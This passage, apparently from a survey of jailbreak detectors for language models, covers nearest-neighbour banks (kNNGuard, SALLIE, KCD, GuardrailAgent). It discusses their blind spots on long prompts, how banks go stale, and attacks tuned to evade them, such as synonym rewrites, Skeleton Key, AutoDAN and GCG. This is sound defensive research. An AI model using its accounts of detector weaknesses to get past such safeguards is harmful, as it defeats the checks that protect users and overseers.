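| As above, with a score every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

With separate banks, the detector uses the long bank for prompts of more than 256 tokens. Each bank has its own means and standard deviations. In the simplified calculation, subtracting the long bank's mean removes most of $\delta$, so the ranking depends on content again. Using separate banks raised the AUROC of the activations to 0.722 without changing the results on short prompts, which the half-and-half bank had made worse.

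The other large gain for the activations came from scoring the prompt at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores. This raised the AUROC to 0.828 without a second pass through the backbone. Using the highest score alone gave 0.815.

The abstract reports 0.828 for the activations and 0.886 for the full detector after these repairs, but no single setup reached both figures. With long prompts in the bank, embeddings from a tiny model that read only the first 256 tokens had an AUROC of about 0.89 on their own. This was as good as anything else in the table, and adding the activations didn't improve it. Replacing that model with one that reads the whole prompt made the results worse. Ronchetti attributes this to the old model cutting stored and new prompts to the same length, while the replacement compresses prompts of very different lengths into one vector each.

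Scoring many windows makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because each extra window is another chance for harmless text to score high. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm were enough to flag the prompt, the detector would wrongly flag about 4% of 1,000-token prompts and 22% of 6,400-token ones. The real increase should be smaller, since neighbouring windows overlap and the detector averages the top two scores. But a defender would need to check the false positive rate separately for long prompts, and Ronchetti reports only AUROC, which doesn't show it.

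The mismatch between a short bank and a long prompt should also arise with jailbreaks, since forum jailbreaks often run to several paragraphs. SALLIE, K-nearest Contrastive Detection and MTK also read last-token activations, so they could suffer from the same shift. Their banks are much larger than kNNGuard's and probably contain prompts of more varied length, which may protect them, but Ronchetti tested only kNNGuard.

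A harmful request buried in a long document is harder to detect than anything in the Aegis test. The closest comparison is the benchmark of made-up answers, where the label depends on one short answer at the end of the text. On that benchmark, none of the fixes raised the activations' AUROC above 0.607 for prompts over 1,000 tokens. For prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, separate banks lowered it from 0.710 to 0.649, while the half-and-half bank raised it to 0.853. Scoring every 256 tokens couldn't help, because every window except the last comes before the answer. It might work better for a request in the middle of a document, since the activations at every later window can reflect the request.

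### Attacks optimised against the detector

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors against prompts that attackers had tuned to evade them. They report that four detectors that read fixed features caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks, while MTK, which uses neighbour ranks, caught 76% with Llama-2 and 85% with Vicuna. They designed the attack on MTK themselves, so a more determined attacker might evade it more often. The other four detectors did not include a highest-similarity filter or a neighbour vote, so the results don't show that nearest-neighbour detectors in general are as robust as MTK.

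## How a bank ages and what it takes to update it

A bank holds the attacks and ordinary prompts that the defender knew about when building it. After that, attackers invent new templates, users find new things to ask, and developers replace the model. Any of these changes can make the detector worse even if the bank stays the same.

### Four things that go stale

The stored attacks go stale when attackers switch to prompts that resemble none of them, sometimes to evade the detector. Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words in jailbreaks with synonyms, to make them less similar to the entries in GuardrailAgent's bank. More of the prompts then got past the similarity lookup, but GuardrailAgent's other check, against summaries of attack papers, compensated for this.

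The ordinary prompts in a bank go out of date when users ask about things the bank doesn't cover, which causes false alarms. Ordinary use can change suddenly, for instance when a company lets its billing chatbot answer legal questions, although supporters of benign-only banks expect it to change slowly.

The threshold goes stale when scores shift. For example, with the Gemma-3 backbone, SALLIE's false-positive rate rose from at most 0.1% on validation data to 6% on test text, though this happened because the data changed, not because time had passed. The validation set that Azov and colleagues used has a little over 15,000 ordinary examples, including images, so at most about 15 of them could score above the threshold. The threshold therefore depends on a small number of unusual prompts.

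A defender can reset the threshold on recent traffic without labelling much of it. To aim for 0.1% false positives on 10,000 prompts, they read the prompts from the highest score down, set aside the real attacks, and put the threshold just below the score of the tenth harmless prompt. Simply flagging the top 0.1% of prompts without reading them could miss most attacks. If 1% of the traffic is attacks and they all score highest, that threshold catches only a tenth of them.

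The vectors all go stale at once when the defender changes the model that computes them. SALLIE, for example, needs a separate set of stored activations for every backbone. This mostly affects detectors that use the protected model's own activations, because every update to that model makes the whole bank obsolete. A defender who uses a separate embedding model can keep it unchanged for as long as they can run it.

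A defender who switches embedding models has to recompute the bank's vectors from the original text, which they may not have kept. Chang and colleagues say that, to protect privacy, GuardrailAgent keeps only summaries or embedding vectors of the user prompts it learns from. That seems reasonable, but a defender would lose any entries stored only as vectors if they switched models.

A defender who changes backbones may need to retune more than the threshold. Azov and colleagues first ran SALLIE with the same settings for Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. Adjusting only the threshold raised Phi-3.5's F1 on images from 0.50 to 0.99, which was better than the 0.96 they got by tuning everything. For Gemma-3, adjusting the threshold left the F1 on images at 0.71, and only full tuning raised it, to 0.83.

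### Why a test on one dataset measures a fresh bank

Many evaluations split one dataset at random, store one part in the bank and test on the other. Both parts then come from the same sources and period, and they share most of their templates.

Suppose a dataset has ten prompts built on one template, and a random 80% of the dataset goes into the bank. The chance that all ten land in the test set is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Even for a template with only three prompts, the chance is under 1%. A random split therefore almost never tests the detector on a template missing from the bank, so it measures recall as of the day the defender builds the bank.

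Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because two prompts can share a template but make different requests. Ronchetti had a similar problem in his benchmark of made-up answers, where several questions can share a source passage, so he dropped every test example that shared a passage or a question with the bank. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to keep all prompts from a template on the same side of the split, or to put only older prompts in the bank and test on newer ones.

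The difference Alanova and colleagues found between templated and varied benchmarks is a better hint of how a bank might age, although those benchmarks differ in subject as well as novelty.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) name three kinds of test in *Alert*. In a full-shot test, every attack template in the test set also appears in the training data. In a few-shot test, only some do. In a zero-shot test, the training data contains ordinary prompts and plainly harmful ones but no jailbreak templates.

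### Attack types the bank lacks

Hua and colleagues ran a few-shot test of K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD). They trained it on two attack families from JailbreakV-28K, a large set of jailbreaks for models that handle images, and tested it on a third. For LLaVA, recall was 94.1% and the false positive rate was 10.1%. With Qwen2.5-VL as the backbone, the layer with the highest F1 score gave 96.1% recall and a 17.8% false positive rate.

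That is encouraging about unseen attacks but much less so about false alarms. The recall figures also pool the new family with the other attacks in the test set, so KCD could have had much lower recall on the new family alone.

Their experiment with multi-turn jailbreaks is more informative because it isolates one new attack type. They added between 0 and 50 multi-turn examples to the training data and tested on 100 others, repeating each setting five times. KCD needed only 5 to 10 examples to improve greatly, and its results on the original datasets held up.

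If $k$ stayed at its default of 50, most of this gain must have come from retraining the projection that turns activations into shorter vectors. KCD's score uses the distance to the 50th nearest attack, so adding ten multi-turn examples to the bank can at best reduce it to the distance of the attack that used to be 40th. That would hardly change the score. The result therefore doesn't show that a handful of new entries is enough to update a bank. Retraining the projection takes more work than adding rows.

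Alert, the detector that Lin and colleagues built for the zero-shot case, learns from the same kind of data that MTK stores but isn't a nearest-neighbour detector. It takes two intermediate vectors that the backbone's fourth layer multiplies together, instead of the usual activation. It averages these vectors over the prompt's tokens, giving less weight to tokens far from those in the training prompts because distant tokens often belong to the noise in a jailbreak template. Two small classifiers then score the averages.

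The evaluation of Alert used three attacks: AutoDAN; Adaptive Attack, an optimisation method; and CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task. About half the test prompts were attacks, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Backbone | Alert, mean accuracy | Best rival | JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.3% | 75.8% | 50.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.0% | 79.5% | 48.8% |
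| Mistral-7B | 94.4% | 55.6% | 51.2% |

Without known jailbreaks for calibration, JBShield caught almost nothing, which is a warning for any detector built around known attacks.

The results for Alert look excellent, but accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms. The F1 scores make it possible to work that out. If $A$ is the accuracy, then

$$\frac{TP}{\text{all test prompts}} = \frac{(1-A)\,F_1}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

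On XSTest, whose harmless prompts are written to sound alarming, Alert with Llama-3 had an accuracy of 96.20% and an F1 of 96.38% for each attack. These figures imply that the attacks it caught made up about 51% of the test prompts. Detectors that caught nothing had an accuracy of 49.4% on this set, so attacks made up about 51% of it and Alert missed none. All of its errors were false alarms, on about 8% of the harmless prompts. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 28% on XSTest with Vicuna, and about 11% on StrongREJECT with all three backbones.

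Alert can recognise new attacks, but at these settings it flags too many harmless prompts to be used in a chatbot. The test was also not entirely blind, because Lin and colleagues picked the fourth layer after studying AutoDAN prompts.

They compared features, looking for individual numbers in the vectors that differ between ordinary and harmful prompts but stay much the same when a jailbreak template surrounds the harmful request. They found many in the two intermediate vectors and almost none in the usual activations. A neighbour search over the intermediate vectors would therefore be worth trying, although the finding may not carry over to last-token activations because their vectors were averages over all tokens.

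### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Measuring ageing properly requires dated prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. The ordinary prompts are real conversations from WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks simulate real use. The researchers drew ten templates a day from 76 in archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and filled in harmful requests. On average, half the draws favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and the other half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The remaining 900 jailbreaks came mainly from forums.

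Their detector is a 3-billion-parameter Llama classifier that they fine-tuned on the first month of data. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also tested weekly retraining, using either correct labels or labels from the previous week's classifier. The table shows recall.

| Detector | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
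| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining, its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The bank does age here, but slowly, and within one style of attack, the hand-written template that works with any request. To keep up with JailbreakChat, a defender would have had to add about eight templates a month, which one person could easily do.

The weekly updates did not help against AutoDAN and GCG, which were not in the dataset. The retrained classifier caught 9% of 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 12% of 1,200 GCG prompts. A detector has time to adapt when attackers improve last month's template, but a new method of attack can defeat it immediately.

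Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for such attacks. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak. The monitor caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. It runs after the model has answered, so it can't replace the filter, but it could add new entries to the filter's bank.

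One variant of the classifier is closer to a bank because it keeps the language model frozen and trains only a small classifier on top, so the vectors never change. At 1% false positives, it caught 96.4% of jailbreaks without updates and 99.9% with weekly retraining on correct labels, so fixed vectors were good enough when the new labels were right. When it learned from its own labels, recall fell to 95.6%.

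Wrong labels would probably do more harm in a bank that uses the highest-similarity rule. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would mislabel about 20 of the 19,650 ordinary prompts as attacks over the ten months, and one with a 1% rate almost 200. If the filter added everything it flagged to its own bank, each mislabelled prompt would keep causing false alarms until somebody deleted it.

No study seems to have followed a nearest-neighbour bank over time in this way. The dataset is public, so someone could freeze a bank after the first month and test both the highest-similarity rule and a vote on the other nine months.

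Chang and colleagues' test of GuardrailAgent's updates comes closest to showing how a bank ages. They added the collected prompts and paper summaries in 30 equal steps, and the system matched the rival defences after one or two steps and kept improving. When it learned only from its own misses, with all the attack families mixed together, the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreaks. Both experiments added material by quantity rather than in date order. They also measured only detection, so it is unclear how many false alarms the growing bank caused.

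### Learning a new attack from a few examples

If attacks keep changing, a defender might do better to update a detector quickly than to seek one that never needs updating. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made this case early, in *Rapid Response*. They used six attack strategies against three models. They showed each defence a few successful examples of a strategy, then tested it on new prompts from the same strategy and on altered versions. For example, the cipher attack used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes in the examples and Morse code in the altered version.

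Each defence also received about 1,000 generated variants per strategy. A language model read an observed jailbreak, summarised how it worked, and wrote similar ones for other harmful requests. With a single real example of each strategy, a guard model fine-tuned on these variants cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. About 12% of attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guard without the variants, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

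Two of the five defences were related to a bank, though none was a plain one. A logistic regression on prompt embeddings, much like the classifiers of Galinkin and Sablotny, got noticeably worse on the altered attacks. The other defence, which showed the guard model the five stored jailbreaks most similar to the prompt before it classified the prompt, held up better. This suggests that similarity search can find relevant examples well even when a decision based on the embeddings alone is unreliable.

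Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the lookup idea in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*. Their system finds the stored harmful requests most similar to the prompt, each paired with a safe answer. It gives these to the protected model as examples to follow instead of flagging the prompt.

The first experiment tested how many examples of a new attack the bank needs. With no defence, Skeleton Key, which tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing, succeeded 53.4% of the time on average over three models. With examples of a different attack, ReNeLLM, in the bank, the average fell only to 42.5%. With four examples of Skeleton Key itself, it fell below 10%.

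They then tested whether the search would find those examples in a large bank. They stored up to 50,000 harmful requests, added a few examples of one new attack, and checked whether the four nearest entries to a new attack prompt were of the same type. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, accuracy approached 100% once the bank held 8 to 16 examples of the attack. Accuracy was lower for an attack that translates the request into Marathi, which they attributed to other multilingual prompts already in the bank.

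This suggests that a search can still find a few new entries in a big bank. But the 50,000 other entries were plain harmful requests with no jailbreak around them, which are easy to tell apart from a prompt with a long template. The search would be harder in a bank full of similar role-play templates. The test also left out harmless prompts in the same style as the attack. If one of those retrieved four jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues' model would only read some irrelevant examples, but a nearest-neighbour detector would block the user.

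### How many entries it takes to change a decision

Finding the new entries is not enough, because the scoring rule also has to give them enough weight. The following calculations are not from any of the papers.

Take kNNGuard's vote at one layer, with 13 neighbours, weights of one over distance, and a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose a new jailbreak has 13 ordinary prompts as its nearest neighbours, all at distance 0.6. This is a little closer than the average of about 0.7 that Ronchetti measured on short inputs. The defender now adds $m$ copies or variants of the jailbreak, each at distance $d$ from the next prompt that uses it. The new entries displace $m$ of the ordinary neighbours, and the attack side wins if

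$$\frac{m}{d} > \frac{13-m}{0.6}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d < \frac{0.6\,m}{13-m}$$

| New entries among the 13 neighbours | They win if their distance is below | Cosine similarity above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Adding one example of a new attack to the bank catches only near-copies of it. With five examples, the detector can catch attacks that differ from them quite a lot. With seven, it can catch an attack even if the examples are slightly further from it than the ordinary prompts are.

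A jailbreak that already resembles some stored attacks is easier to catch by updating the bank. If four of its 13 neighbours at one layer are stored attacks at distance 0.6, one new entry closer than 0.15 is enough at that layer. But this has to happen at enough of kNNGuard's nine layers to move the combined score, and a confident embedding score can still override the result.

Other detectors need different numbers of entries. The calculation for SALLIE's plain vote assumes that the new entries are the nearest neighbours at every layer and that all other neighbours are ordinary.

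| Detector | Neighbours | Threshold | New entries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-similarity filter | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3, text | 3 | 0.61 | 2 |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5, text | 5 | 0.65 | 4 |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2, text | 11 | 0.85 | 10 |
| KCD, without retraining | 50 | varies | up to 50 |

With Phi-3.5, three examples of a new attack added to the bank would supply 48 of the 80 votes. SALLIE needs 52, so three examples would not be enough to detect the attack.

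The highest-similarity rule is the easiest to update, at the price of extra false alarms that no number of ordinary prompts nearby can outvote.

For the voting detectors, the obvious way to turn one observed attack into five or ten entries is to generate variants, as Peng and colleagues do. These variants also add votes against harmless prompts in the same style. A sensible precaution would be to add harmless prompts with the same structure, such as innocent role-play requests alongside a role-play jailbreak.

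### What an update costs

Updating the bank takes little compute. Abdelfattah and colleagues built even their 13,854-prompt bank for kNNGuard in 6.89 minutes. Fine-tuning its backbone with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, took 6.97 hours, about 60 times as long. Adding one attack takes a single pass through the backbone, after which kNNGuard should recompute the means, standard deviations and layer weights that depend on the whole bank.

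These times don't include the human work of checking labels, resetting the threshold and, above all, noticing new attacks. GuardrailAgent relies on inspecting the model's answers to notice them. When Chang and colleagues tested the system on jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, the first check missed 13.7%, and the inspection of the answers caught only 15.9% of those misses.

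At that rate, if each attempt had the same independent chance of being caught, an attacker with a new template would get about five harmful answers on average before the system stored the first copy. Peng and colleagues point out that fast updates work well when each failure does little damage, because there is time to fix the problem, but may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause serious harm.
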